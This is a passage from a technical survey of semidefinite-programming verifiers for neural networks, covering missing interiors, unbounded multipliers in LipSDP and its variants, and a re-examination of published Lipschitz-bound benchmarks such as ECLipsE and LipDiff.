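Their main result is that existing methods fail on 41% of the problems and the new methods solve 88% of those. In the table, SDP-IP fails on 144 of the 350 instances, or 41%. B-Remove alone would solve 127 of these, or 88%, and its 17 failures are all at sixteen layers. The 88% therefore measures the gain from deleting a customary constraint.

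Earlier SDP verifiers took the bounds on hidden neurons from linear programming, where the triangle relaxation of a ReLU requires them, but the SDP does not need them. Ueda and colleagues found that the bounds did little to tighten the result and greatly reduced the number of instances the solver could finish. They conclude that the bounds do more harm than good and advise testing any additional constraint on networks with at least ten layers, preferably more than twenty.

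The tightness comparison includes only instances that every method solved. LayerSDP solved one instance in fifty at ten layers and none beyond, so almost all the compared networks have at most eight layers, and how much tightness B-Remove loses at twelve or sixteen layers is unknown. "Solved" here means that two objectives agreed, which Kočvara found to be a poor guide to accuracy. It does not mean that the program proved the label safe.

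It is also unclear whether B-Remove works by restoring the interior. In the strict-feasibility test without the hidden bounds, the best $\lambda$ averaged $9\times10^{-10}$ at ten layers and $-4\times10^{-10}$ at twelve. By that measure, the twelve-layer programs without hidden bounds have about as little interior as the ten-layer programs with them. Yet SDPA solved every twelve-layer instance with B-Remove and hardly any ten-layer instance with the standard methods. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different image sizes and solvers, but the size of the interior alone does not seem to determine whether a solver finishes. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) makes a similar general point, that a missing interior can worsen numerical behaviour but having one does not guarantee stability.

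D-Scale and W-Scale fail, although rescaling succeeds for the LipSDP chain. This kind of rescaling is a congruence, which cannot make a singular matrix positive definite. It therefore cannot create an interior, but it can enlarge one that is thin because the coordinates have unequal scales.

Ueda and colleagues did not try facial reduction because each step requires solving more SDPs, which could add instabilities. A version designed for the layer structure of networks might avoid this, and they leave developing one to future research.

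### From twenty neurons to larger networks

The experiments used tiny networks, with 20 neurons per layer, and varied only the depth. This also changed the total number of neurons, from 40 to 320, which could in principle explain the loss of interior. The benchmark networks allow a rough check, because two layers of 100 neurons have the same total as ten layers of 20. Two of the three two-layer networks gave a $\lambda$ above $5\times10^{-5}$, while the ten-layer networks gave values near or below $10^{-10}$. Depth therefore looks like the more important factor, though the networks also differed in training and image size, and one instance of each is very little evidence.

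The collapse also began at about the same depth in the two main experiments. Existing methods collapsed between eight and ten layers with 784 pixels and double precision, and the test program collapsed at a similar depth with 25 pixels and 512-bit numbers. If rounding errors were the only cause, the extra precision should have moved the collapse to deeper networks.

Other features may not carry over. All the small networks were fully connected, and Ueda and colleagues do not report their accuracy. A sixteen-layer network with 20 neurons per layer is hard to train, and if most of its neurons respond weakly to the input, those neurons have narrow bounds, which alone limit $\lambda$. A wide network or one with skip connections could lose its interior more slowly, but nobody has measured this with enough numerical precision to tell.

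For much larger networks, the computation becomes prohibitive before the loss of interior does. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the vanishing interior is a more fundamental obstacle than computation, but recent work on these verifiers still focuses on reducing computation. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the restriction to small models to cubic complexity, and combines the SDP relaxation with fast bound propagation. *(DNN)^2* (2026) reports the same cubic growth for each iteration of an interior-point method, and replaces the large matrix with a product of thin ones. This factorisation does not need a positive definite matrix, but it makes the problem nonconvex, so a local solution proves nothing until it is shown to be globally optimal for the SDP. That proof uses a dual solution, which may not exist when the original program has no interior.

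A label can also be certified without reaching the dual optimum, because any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the score difference, even if no solution attains the optimum. In the first two-by-two program, with the primal and dual exchanged, every pair with $xy\ge1$ gives a valid bound of $x$, and $y=1{,}000$ allows a bound within 0.001 of the unattainable best value. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) used a first-order method on the dual and raised the share of test images with a proven label from 1% to 88% for an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Ueda and colleagues excluded such methods because the methods' stopping rules cannot show whether an interior exists, but certifying a label does not require knowing that.

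## Unbounded multipliers in Lipschitz programs

At any depth, some choice of multipliers makes LipSDP's matrix positive definite, so LipSDP does not have the defect that Ueda and colleagues found in label-verification programs. It can still be ill-posed because its dual may have no interior, in which case the multipliers can grow without limit.

### Strict feasibility at every depth

For slopes between 0 and 1, the pivots are $M_0=I$ and $M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i$. Give every neuron in layer $i$ the same multiplier $\lambda_i>0$, and let $b_i$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$. Then

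$$M_i\succeq\bigl(\lambda_i-\tfrac14b_i\lambda_i^2\bigr)I,$$

which is positive definite whenever $\lambda_i<4/b_i$. One can therefore go through the layers in order and pick a small enough multiplier for each. The last condition, $M_{N-1}-F\,W_N^\top W_N\succ0$, then holds for any sufficiently small positive $F$.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend their layer-by-layer method to local Lipschitz bounds in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. They use $\lambda_i=2/b_i$, the middle of the allowed range, to prove that the small program at each layer always has a solution.

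*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a shorter argument for one hidden layer, using the formulation that minimises $\rho=L^2$, but the argument needs a small correction. It sets every multiplier to $\tfrac12\|W_2\|^2$, which makes the block for the hidden neurons singular. With a single neuron and nonzero weights, that block is zero while the entries beside it are not, so the inequality fails for every $\rho$. Doubling the multipliers makes the block definite, and the inequality then holds for any large enough $\rho$.

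Since LipSDP is strictly feasible, it has the same optimal value as its dual. But strict feasibility does not guarantee that any finite multipliers reach this value.

### Why the dual loses its interior

The dual variable $Z$ is a positive semidefinite matrix of the same size as $M$. One can think of it as the average of $uu^\top$ over a collection of vectors $u$, each listing a change in the input and in every hidden neuron's output. The network need not be able to produce these changes. The dual minimises the average of $\|\Delta x\|^2$, subject to the average of $\|\Delta y\|^2$ being 1 and the average of $\Delta z\,(\Delta v-\Delta z)$ being at least zero for every neuron. A strictly feasible $Z$ is positive definite and makes the average of $\Delta z\,(\Delta v-\Delta z)$ strictly positive for every neuron.

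Suppose some multipliers can grow without bound, in fixed proportions $d_j\ge0$, without violating the matrix inequality or lowering $F$. The matrix that this growth adds to $M$ must be positive semidefinite, since otherwise $M$ would eventually have a negative eigenvalue. Its quadratic form is $-\sum_jd_j\,\Delta z_j(\Delta v_j-\Delta z_j)$, so the average of this form over the vectors $u$ is at least zero. A strictly feasible $Z$ would make the same average negative, so no such $Z$ exists and the dual has no interior. This agrees with a general theorem, cited by Ueda and colleagues, that both programs have bounded optimal solutions if both are strictly feasible.

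Pruning, which sets small weights to zero to save computation, can produce this situation. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(wx_2+b)$$

and suppose that pruning has set $w=0$. The second neuron now has a constant output, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Its multiplier $\lambda_2$ appears only on the diagonal of $M$, so nothing limits it from above. In the dual, $\Delta v_2=0$ forces the average of $\Delta z_2^2$ to be zero, which puts a zero on the diagonal of $Z$.

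With the best value for the other multiplier, $\lambda_1=2$, the bound is

$$L^2=1+\frac1{\lambda_2}.$$

No finite $\lambda_2$ gives the exact answer. Setting $\lambda_2=100$ gives $L\approx1.005$, which is good enough for most purposes, but bringing $F$ within $10^{-8}$ of its limit requires $\lambda_2$ to be about $10^8$. If the two neurons fed separate outputs instead, every $\lambda_2\ge1$ would be optimal, so an optimum would exist but the set of optimal multipliers would be unbounded.

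The barrier in an interior-point method worsens the problem because it favors a large determinant, and here the determinant grows with $\lambda_2$. At a fixed barrier weight $\mu$, the barrier problem therefore has no optimum, and $\lambda_2$ can keep rising after further increases no longer noticeably improve the bound. If $\lambda_2$ reaches $10^{12}$, an eigenvalue routine will typically make an error of about $10^{-4}$ on the resulting matrix, which may hide a real violation elsewhere.

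The simplest fix is to delete the neuron and add its constant contribution to the next layer's bias, which removes the multiplier without changing the function. Deleting a neuron that is almost pruned would change the function slightly. With $w=10^{-6}$, the best $\lambda_2$ for such a neuron is $2/w^2=2\times10^{12}$, which is finite but no easier to handle. Fixing its multiplier at 100 keeps the bound valid and raises $L$ by about 0.5%.

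### Neurons with a fixed slope

Local Lipschitz bounds produce many more such multipliers. A local bound covers only pairs of inputs in a given region, here a ball of radius $r$ around one input. Inside a small ball, many ReLU neurons stay on or stay off, so their slopes are known exactly.

To find these neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani first bound how far each neuron's input can move. They use the pivot $M_{i-1}$, which limits the changes in the previous layer, to compute a Lipschitz bound $\ell_j$ for the input of neuron $j$, where $\ell_j^2$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$. If the neuron's input is $v_c$ at the centre of the ball, it stays between $v_c-r\ell_j$ and $v_c+r\ell_j$ throughout the ball. For example, with $v_c=3$, $\ell_j=2$ and $r=1$, it lies between 1 and 5, so the ReLU is always on and its slope is exactly 1. With $v_c=1$ instead, the range is $-1$ to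 3 and the neuron may switch.

Each neuron has its own slope range $[\alpha_j,\beta_j]$ and contributes the following term to the quadratic form of $M$:

$$\lambda_j(\Delta z_j-\alpha_j\Delta v_j)(\Delta z_j-\beta_j\Delta v_j).$$

If $\alpha_j=\beta_j$, the term is $\lambda_j(\Delta z_j-\alpha_j\Delta v_j)^2$. This is never negative, so raising $\lambda_j$ cannot break the matrix inequality. The term penalizes changes that violate $\Delta z_j=\alpha_j\Delta v_j$, and it enforces this equation completely only as $\lambda_j\to\infty$.

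Completing the square in $\Delta z_j$ shows which multipliers have an upper limit. The smallest value of the neuron's term is $-\tfrac14\lambda_j(\beta_j-\alpha_j)^2\Delta v_j^2$. Given a positive definite $M_{i-1}$, positive multipliers in layer $i$ therefore keep the matrix positive definite exactly when

$$M_{i-1}-\tfrac14\,W_i^\top\Lambda_i(D_\beta-D_\alpha)^2W_i\succ0,$$

where $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$ have the slope limits on their diagonals. A neuron with a fixed slope drops out of this condition, and so does one with no incoming weights.

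### One fixed and one switching neuron

Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for inputs between $-1$ and 1. The first neuron is always on and the second switches at zero. The local Lipschitz constant is 2. Substituting $e=\Delta z_1-\Delta x$, the amount by which the first neuron's slope equation fails, turns the condition into

$$\Delta x^2+\lambda_1e^2+\lambda_2\Delta z_2(\Delta z_2-\Delta x)-F(\Delta x+e+\Delta z_2)^2\ge0.$$

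For fixed multipliers, the smallest bound is

$$L^2=\frac1{\lambda_1}+\frac{1+2\lambda_2}{\lambda_2-\lambda_2^2/4},$$

where $\lambda_2$ must lie between 0 and 4. The best $\lambda_2$ is 1, which gives $L^2=4+1/\lambda_1$. The bound approaches 2 as $\lambda_1$ grows, but never reaches it.

This contradicts part of a proposition by Xu and Sivaranjani. They correctly show that raising the multiplier of a fixed neuron never lowers the best objective. But they claim that some finite value attains the optimum, which they infer from strict feasibility and a finite optimal value. Those two properties guarantee only that the dual attains its optimum. The remedy they propose does not depend on this claim, since a large finite multiplier gets close enough to the optimum.

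The example also shows why the multiplier of a fixed neuron should be fairly large. With both multipliers at 1 and the ordinary slope range of 0 to 1 for both neurons, the bound is exactly 2. If we keep those multipliers and use the fact that the first slope is fixed, the bound rises to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never loosen the optimal bound, but their proof holds the multipliers constant, and in that case the bound can loosen, as it does here. The theorem is still true because the multipliers can be chosen again for the new ranges.

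### From one layer to the next

If the solver returns a huge $\lambda_1$ in this example, the damage begins with the next pivot. Its first diagonal entry is

$$\lambda_1-\frac{\lambda_1^2}{1+\lambda_1}=\frac{\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_1},$$

which is close to 1. The recursion computes the left-hand side, a difference between two numbers of size $\lambda_1$. At $\lambda_1=10^{12}$ only about four correct digits remain. At $10^{16}$, double precision rounds $1+\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_1$, and the entry can come out as 0. The computed pivot is then not positive definite, although the exact one is.

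In a wide layer, large values also remain in the pivot. Xu and Sivaranjani tested random networks with five inputs, some with 40 neurons per layer. Suppose 30 neurons in the first hidden layer of one of these 40-neuron-wide networks have fixed slopes. Their outputs depend linearly on the five inputs, so changes in these outputs span at most five dimensions. In the remaining 25 or more dimensions, every nonzero change violates the slope equations. If the 30 neurons share a multiplier $\lambda$, the pivot has at least 25 eigenvalues of size $\lambda$ or more. Its smallest eigenvalue is still at most $1/L_1^2$, where $L_1$ is the Lipschitz constant up to that layer, so both scales appear in one matrix in the program for the next layer.

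Sparse connections can carry the large multipliers into later layers. Consider a neuron without a bias whose only input comes, with weight $w$, from a neuron that is always off. Its input is always 0, exactly at the corner of the ReLU, so the method counts it as switching. If the always-off neuron has multiplier $\lambda$, the best multiplier for this neuron on its own is $2\lambda/w^2$, or $8\lambda$ when $w=0.5$. Its pivot is only half its multiplier, so a similar connection in the next layer would increase the multiplier by a factor of four rather than eight, to $32\lambda$.

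### Limiting the multipliers

If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope inside the ball, the layer is an affine map there. Xu and Sivaranjani remove such a layer from the program by merging it with the next one, replacing $W_{i+1}$ with $W_{i+1}D_\alpha W_i$. The merged network computes the same outputs inside the ball, and the resulting bound equals the limit as the multipliers go to infinity, so merging does not loosen it. A strict proof has to allow for rounding in the matrix product. When all hidden layers are affine, the whole network reduces to a single matrix, whose spectral norm is the exact local Lipschitz constant. This explains why the bound for one of their five-layer networks fell to 0.235, the norm of the gradient at the centre, once the radius was 1/625.

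In a layer with both switching and fixed neurons, their most accurate variant solves a smaller program that contains only the switching neurons. It then gives every fixed neuron a multiplier equal to $l_i$ times the average of the multipliers from that program. They describe $l_i$ as moderately large and used 100 for their random networks. The final bound remains valid because they restore all the neurons before computing the pivot and compute $F$ from the complete pivots.

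The choice of multipliers affects how tight the bound is. In the two-neuron example, the smaller program gives $\lambda_2=2$, and the rule then sets $\lambda_1=200$. The result is $L^2=5+1/200$, a bound of about 2.24, which is some 12% too high and worse than the norm-product bound of 2. Most of the excess arises because the smaller program omits the fixed neuron's effect on the output and so gives the wrong $\lambda_2$; very little comes from the finite $\lambda_1$. Keeping $\lambda_1$ at 200 and solving again for $\lambda_2$ with both neurons present would give a bound of 2.001, but would require another SDP per layer. The faster variant, which uses one multiplier for the whole layer, would set both multipliers to 2 and give a bound of 2.35.

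Something similar may have happened in one of their experiments. For a 30-layer network, the most accurate variant's bound rose from 0.00211 to 0.00221 when the radius shrank from 1/125 to 1/625, although an exact optimum could not have risen. The method chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, which could also explain the increase.

Small losses from finite multipliers add up in wide layers. With one hidden layer and one output, a fixed neuron with output weight $w_j$ adds $w_j^2/\lambda_j$ to $L^2$. A thousand such neurons with output weights of 1 and multipliers of 200 add 5 to $L^2$, which is significant if their effects on the output mostly cancel and the true Lipschitz constant is small.

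Xu and Sivaranjani also cap every multiplier, including those of switching neurons. Lowering a multiplier to a positive cap cannot break the layer's condition, because it only reduces the matrix subtracted from $M_{i-1}$. But anyone who caps the multipliers after solving the full LipSDP has to recompute the pivots and $F$, because the old $F$ may no longer be valid.

A cap can make the bound much looser if the weights are badly scaled. In a chain of single neurons with five weights of 0.1, the best multipliers are $200$, $20{,}000$, $2\times10^6$ and $2\times10^8$, and the Lipschitz constant is $10^{-5}$. A cap of $10^6$ raises the bound to about $10^{-4}$, ten times too high. Rescaling the weights first makes all four multipliers equal to 2, so the same cap has no effect.

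The most serious danger to validity is classifying a neuron as fixed when it can switch. The program then imposes an equation that does not always hold, and an eigenvalue check on $M$ will not detect the error. This could happen if rounding makes $\ell_j$ slightly too small for a neuron whose computed range ends just short of zero. Widening each range slightly before classifying the neurons prevents the error. At worst, a few fixed neurons then count as switching, which may loosen the bound but keeps it valid.

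## Splitting the program for deep and wide networks

LipSDP puts every layer into one matrix, and the computation needed to solve the program rises steeply with network size. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that it grows on the order of $n^4m^4$, so a network twice as deep takes about sixteen times as long. Several methods avoid the large matrix by working with a few layers at a time or by replacing the matrix constraint with an eigenvalue calculation. A smaller program isn't necessarily better conditioned, and how solver error affects the final bound depends on the method.

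### Overlapping pieces of one matrix

The LipSDP matrix is zero outside its three diagonals of blocks. A matrix with this pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite pieces that each cover two neighbouring layers. Chordal-LipSDP, introduced by Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, uses this fact to replace the single large constraint with many small ones. The rescaled chain of four weights shows how it works:

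$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

is the sum of three overlapping copies of

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

with each 2 on the diagonal shared equally between two copies. In general, the pivots supply a way to share. The piece for layers $i-1$ and $i$ takes $M_{i-1}$ in its first block and $\tfrac14\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i$ in its second. What remains of $\Lambda_i$ is $M_i$, which goes into the next piece. The decomposition therefore loses no accuracy in exact arithmetic.

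Splitting the program helps most when the input is small. With 4 inputs and 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full matrix has 5,004 rows and no piece has more than 200. With 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full matrix has 1,284 rows and the largest piece still has 884.

If the pieces add up exactly to $M$ and none has an eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon$, then $M$ has none below $-2\varepsilon$, however deep the network is, because each layer appears in at most two pieces. But a solver that treats the pieces as separate unknowns makes them add up only to within its tolerance, and the mismatch can lower the smallest eigenvalue further. So, as with the undivided program, a run that stops early does not prove a bound until someone substitutes the multipliers back into $M$ and checks it. The decomposition also does not change the scale of the numbers. In the unscaled chain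 with weights of 10, the last piece is about ten thousand times smaller than the first, so the weights still need rescaling.

Splitting also makes the optimum more degenerate. The four-by-four matrix above has one zero eigenvalue, but each of its three pieces also has one, so the solver has to approach three boundaries at once.

Xu and Sivaranjani point out that Chordal-LipSDP's bounds are valid only when its parameter $\tau$ is 0. They cite the counterexample that refuted LipSDP-Network as the reason other values fail. They therefore left the method out of their comparison, although it would have been a fair competitor with $\tau=0$.

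### Cutting the network and multiplying the bounds

A cruder approach is to cut the network into groups of consecutive layers, bound each group with LipSDP, and multiply the results. By the composition rule, the product is a valid bound if every factor is. Cutting after every layer gives the norm product.

Splitting the program makes the optimal $F$ much larger. If a 70-layer network consists of seven groups with a bound of 10 each, the optimal $F$ is $10^{-2}$ in every group, while a single program with the same overall bound would have $F=10^{-14}$. Errors in the group bounds compound, so seven bounds that are each 1% too high give a product about 7% too high. If any group's bound is too low, the product is not a proven bound, and if any group yields no bound, there is none for the whole network.

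The price is that the program no longer knows how the groups interact. The 2025 paper by Xu and Sivaranjani allows an estimate of this cost, though they do not make the comparison themselves. They ran LipSDP-Neuron on random networks cut into ten-layer groups, and also ran GLipSDP, a method by Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) that treats the network as a whole. On 20 smaller networks GLipSDP and uncut LipSDP-Neuron agreed to every printed decimal, so GLipSDP can stand in for the uncut program here. With 60 neurons per layer, the bounds were:

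| Layers | Norm product | GLipSDP, uncut | LipSDP-Neuron, cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $5.1\times10^4$ | 0.577 | 1.289 | 2.2 |
| 40 | $3.1\times10^5$ | 0.078 | 0.239 | 3.1 |
| 50 | $1.0\times10^9$ | 5.321 | 24.916 | 4.7 |
| 60 | $3.3\times10^{10}$ | 3.410 | 24.717 | 7.2 |
| 70 | $7.4\times10^{13}$ | 200.7 | 1,760 | 8.8 |

Each cut loosens the bound by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.5. This loss appears to come from ignoring interactions across the cut rather than from solver error, which would probably vary more.

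### One small program per layer

ECLipsE goes through the layers in order. At layer $i$ the pivot $M_{i-1}$ is already fixed, and a small SDP chooses the multipliers $\Lambda_i$ that give the largest $c_i$ with

$$M_i\succeq c_i\,W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}.$$

$1/\sqrt{c_i}$ is a Lipschitz bound for the map from the network's input to the inputs of layer $i+1$. So ECLipsE makes the bound up to each layer as small as possible, without considering the effect on later layers. Its computation grows like $nm^4$, which is linear in depth but scales no better with width than LipSDP.

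The pivot $M_i$ is quadratic in $\Lambda_i$, so the solver works on a larger matrix that is linear in $\Lambda_i$. In the 2024 version, one corner of that matrix is an identity block, which can never become singular, but building the matrix requires the square root of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$. The 2025 version avoids the square root by putting the previous pivot, $M_{i-1}$, in that corner, but this pivot may have tiny eigenvalues.

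The algorithm passes only the multipliers to the next layer. It recomputes each pivot from them and calculates the final bound from the last pivot. It never uses the solver's value of $c_i$, so an overstated value does not change the bound. Poor multipliers give either a looser bound or a pivot that is not positive definite, which a check of the pivot detects. A small SDP that stops early can therefore still contribute to a valid bound.

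How much a poor choice costs later follows from the recursion. Suppose an error leaves a pivot that is at least $s$ times the intended one, for some $s<1$. Multiplying all later multipliers by $s$ then gives

$$s\Lambda-\tfrac14(s\Lambda)W(sM)^{-1}W^\top(s\Lambda)=s\bigl(\Lambda-\tfrac14\Lambda WM^{-1}W^\top\Lambda\bigr),$$

so the later pivots also shrink by no more than the factor $s$, and the final $L$ rises by at most $1/\sqrt s$. Losses multiply from layer to layer but do not amplify one another. If the pivots of 99 hidden layers each lose 0.1%, the final bound is about 5% too high.

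This argument concerns relative errors, but solvers use absolute tolerances. Once the bound up to some layer reaches $10^4$, the best $c_i$ is $10^{-8}$, and the small SDP has the same difficulty as the large one. Multiplying the pivot by a constant before each SDP and dividing it out afterwards would avoid this. Xu and Sivaranjani instead avoided the problem in their test networks by scaling every weight matrix to a random norm between 0.4 and 1.8, because a very large or very small Lipschitz constant "may cause numerical issues".

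One of the later experiments may show what happens without this precaution. In the 2025 tests on networks with 120 neurons per layer and norms between 0.8 and 2.5, the closed-form method ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds 13 times as large as ECLipsE's at 30 layers, 35 at 40, 85 at 50 and 176 at 60, so the advantage of solving the small SDPs grew with depth. In another test, which compared the local versions of the two methods on a large input region with 128 neurons and norms between 2 and 2.5, the advantage was 11-fold at 30 layers but only 8-fold at 60, where the bounds were above $10^{14}$. At that size the best $c_i$ is around $10^{-28}$. The local version of ECLipsE falls back on the closed form at any layer where the SDP result fails a check, which would produce this pattern. However, the activation functions also differed between the tests, and Xu and Sivaranjani do not comment on the drop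 or say how often the fallback occurred.

### Bounds without a solver

ECLipsE-Fast needs no SDP. It gives every neuron in layer $i$ the multiplier $\lambda_i=2/b_i$, where $b_i$ is again the largest eigenvalue of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$.

The computation falls to order $nm^3$. For a random network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, it took 15.6 seconds on a laptop.

The pivot is now $M_i=\lambda_iI-\tfrac14\lambda_i^2W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$. The eigenvalues of $W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top$ lie between 0 and $b_i$, so those of $M_i$ lie between $1/b_i$ and $2/b_i$. This has several consequences:

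- The condition number of every pivot is at most 2. Inverting the pivots loses almost no accuracy, and because the method has no absolute tolerance, the overall scale does no harm unless numbers overflow or underflow.
- Since $M_i\succeq I/b_i$, the next value satisfies $b_{i+1}\le\|W_{i+1}\|^2b_i$. The final bound can therefore never exceed the norm product, and a computed value noticeably above it would reveal a mistake.
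- An inexact $b_i$ is harmless as long as it is more than half the true value, because the pivot stays positive definite. Only the last singular value, which gives the bound itself, must not come out too low.

The same property limits how tight the bound can be, because a large improvement on the norm product requires badly conditioned pivots. ECLipsE-Fast's condition numbers are at most 2, so it can improve on the norm product by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ per hidden layer. For the 70-layer network in the table above, this limit is a factor of $2.4\times10^{10}$. ECLipsE-Fast achieved a factor of $2.7\times10^7$ on that network, and GLipSDP achieved $3.7\times10^{11}$.

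ECLipsE-Gen-CF, the 2025 generalisation, allows a different slope range for each neuron. Its closed form requires one end of each range to be zero, so it widens any range that doesn't meet this condition. For example, a ReLU neuron that is always on has a slope of exactly 1, but the formula uses the range 0 to 1, which discards most of the information about that neuron. The bound is therefore valid but loose. On the five-layer network whose local bound fell to 0.235, the closed form still gave 10.27 at a radius of 1/3125. With 30 layers it gave about 600,000, compared with 0.0015 from the variants that solve small SDPs. Since rounding barely affects these formulas, this gap comes from the widened slope ranges and the shared multipliers.

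### Turning the constraint into an eigenvalue

The correction for a solution that slightly violates the matrix inequality can itself serve as the objective. In the form that minimises $\rho=L^2$, one minimises the corrected bound

$$\rho+\varepsilon\Bigl(1+\sum_iL_i^2\Bigr)$$

over $\rho$ and nonnegative multipliers, with $\varepsilon$ set to the largest eigenvalue or to zero if that is negative. No matrix constraint remains. Each step needs only the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, which a computer can find by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. LipDiff, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), also converts the SDP into an eigenvalue problem, so that it can run in machine-learning software such as PyTorch. The formula above is a simple conversion of this kind, not necessarily LipDiff's own.

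Stopping such a method early gives a looser but still valid bound, because the corrected bound holds at every point the optimiser visits. However, iterative routines usually approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping the inner eigenvalue calculation too soon makes $\varepsilon$ too small and can make the bound invalid.

The clearest cases of inflation are in published tests of LipDiff. Xu and Sivaranjani ran it on 20 random networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. In their table, LipDiff's bounds for 14 of the networks are between about 200 and $8\times10^{14}$ times the norm product. For the other six, the bounds improve on the norm product by at most 9%, although the paper says that LipDiff consistently gave invalid estimates above the norm product. The 14 inflated bounds are also valid in the sense used here, since any number above the norm product is above the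 Lipschitz constant, but they are useless because the norm product is a tighter bound.

The failures occurred in the networks with the largest norm products. All six networks with a norm product of $1.3\times10^7$ or less gave a bound below that product, and all 14 with a norm product of $5.6\times10^8$ or more gave a bound above it. Neither depth nor width separates the two groups as cleanly. Rounding could explain a threshold between these values. If the norm product is $P$, the matrix in the conversion above can contain entries of size $P^2$, which gives an eigenvalue routine an error of about $10^{-16}P^2$. The factor in brackets is also of order $P^2$ when the weights are large, so the error in $L^2$ is about $10^{-16}P^4$. The error in $L$ is then about $10^{-8}P^2$, which exceeds $P$ once $P$ is above $10^8$. This is a rough estimate, and many of the recorded values are far larger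 than it predicts.

Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 2024 tests LipDiff also exceeded the norm product, by factors of 1.7 to 2.6 million, on networks whose norm products were only between 0.01 and 261. One network, with 50 layers of 80 neurons, appears in two tables. Every other method has the same result in both, but LipDiff's is 5.32 times the norm product in one and 5.51 times in the other. The two runs evidently ended at different points, which suggests that the optimiser had not converged.

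LipDiff's bound can be far above the optimum even when it is below the norm product. In the 2025 grid of smaller networks, its bounds were 1.5 to 2.9 times those of LipSDP-Neuron at five layers, 21 to 28 times at ten layers, and 6,500 to 16,000 times at 25 layers. Comparing LipDiff only with the norm product would not have revealed these gaps.

### Random networks

The two ECLipsE papers test very different kinds of random networks. The 2024 tests covered 40 networks with 2 to 100 layers of 20 to 100 neurons, four inputs and one output, with a limit of 15 minutes. Where LipSDP-Neuron finished, its bound was between 26% and 85% of the norm product, and ECLipsE's bound was within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's. Xu and Sivaranjani concluded that choosing the multipliers one layer at a time loosens the bound only slightly.

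The 2025 grid gives another picture. It has 20 ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, five inputs and two outputs, with norms between 0.8 and 2.5 and a limit of ten minutes. The bounds for the networks with 40 neurons per layer, as percentages of the norm product, were:

| Method | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers | 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 16% | 2.4% | 0.32% | 0.062% | 0.0087% |
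| ECLipsE | 20% | 4.4% | 0.76% | 0.20% | 0.037% |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 36% | 11% | 2.8% | 0.98% | 0.31% |
| LipDiff | 45% | 64% | 74% | 97% | 99% |

Across the grid, ECLipsE's bound was 1.2 to 9.1 times that of LipSDP-Neuron. On the 70-layer network with 60 neurons, it was 45 times GLipSDP's. The local variant with a multiplier per neuron uses extra information about the input region, yet its bound was looser than the global LipSDP-Neuron bound in 11 of the 20 networks. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time loosens the bound more when the norm product is loose than when it is already fairly tight.

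ECLipsE also did better against cut networks in the 2024 tests than in the 2025 tests. In 2024, on 50-layer networks with 150 and 200 neurons, its bounds were 74% and 77% of the norm product, slightly tighter than the 76% and 79% from LipSDP-Neuron with a splitting size of five, and took about the same time. In 2025, cut LipSDP-Neuron was tighter than ECLipsE on all 20 large networks, by factors of 1.6 to 5.2, though it used three processors at once. So solving ten-layer pieces well can give a tighter bound than solving the whole network greedily.

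These results also provide a partial check on the solvers. ECLipsE produces a certificate for the same program that LipSDP-Neuron solves, so a LipSDP-Neuron bound above ECLipsE's would mean that numerical error had inflated it, and no such case appears in either paper. GLipSDP agrees with LipSDP-Neuron on all 20 networks of the smaller grid, even where the bound is less than a ten-thousandth of the norm product. LipSDP therefore shows no sign of numerical trouble on networks with moderate norms and up to 25 layers of 60 neurons.

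### Timeouts, crashes and missing bounds

Most failures in these experiments were timeouts. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 303 seconds for 20 layers and exceeded the 15-minute limit at 30, while LipSDP-Layer exceeded it at 50. ECLipsE took 157 seconds for 100 layers, and ECLipsE-Fast took 0.14 seconds. ECLipsE also timed out on wider networks, exceeding 30 minutes at 50 layers of 300 neurons. In the 2025 tests, GLipSDP finished all the large networks with 60 neurons within the one-hour limit, but only one of those with 80. GeoLip, the SDP method of Wang, Prakriya and Jha, crashed on the smallest of the large networks. Xu and Sivaranjani don't explain the crash, but GeoLip could have run out of memory.

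Documented numerical failures are rare outside LipDiff, partly because neither paper lists the solver's status for each network. The 2024 network with 100 layers of 20 neurons is a likely case. LipSDP-Neuron ran on it for 373 seconds and LipSDP-Layer for 343, both well within the limit, but the table of bounds has no entry for either, and the paper does not explain why. ECLipsE's bound for that network rounds to 0.000, so it is below 0.0005. In Fazlyab and colleagues' version of the program, the objective $L^2$ is then below $2.5\times10^{-7}$, close enough to a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ that the solver could return zero or a negative number.

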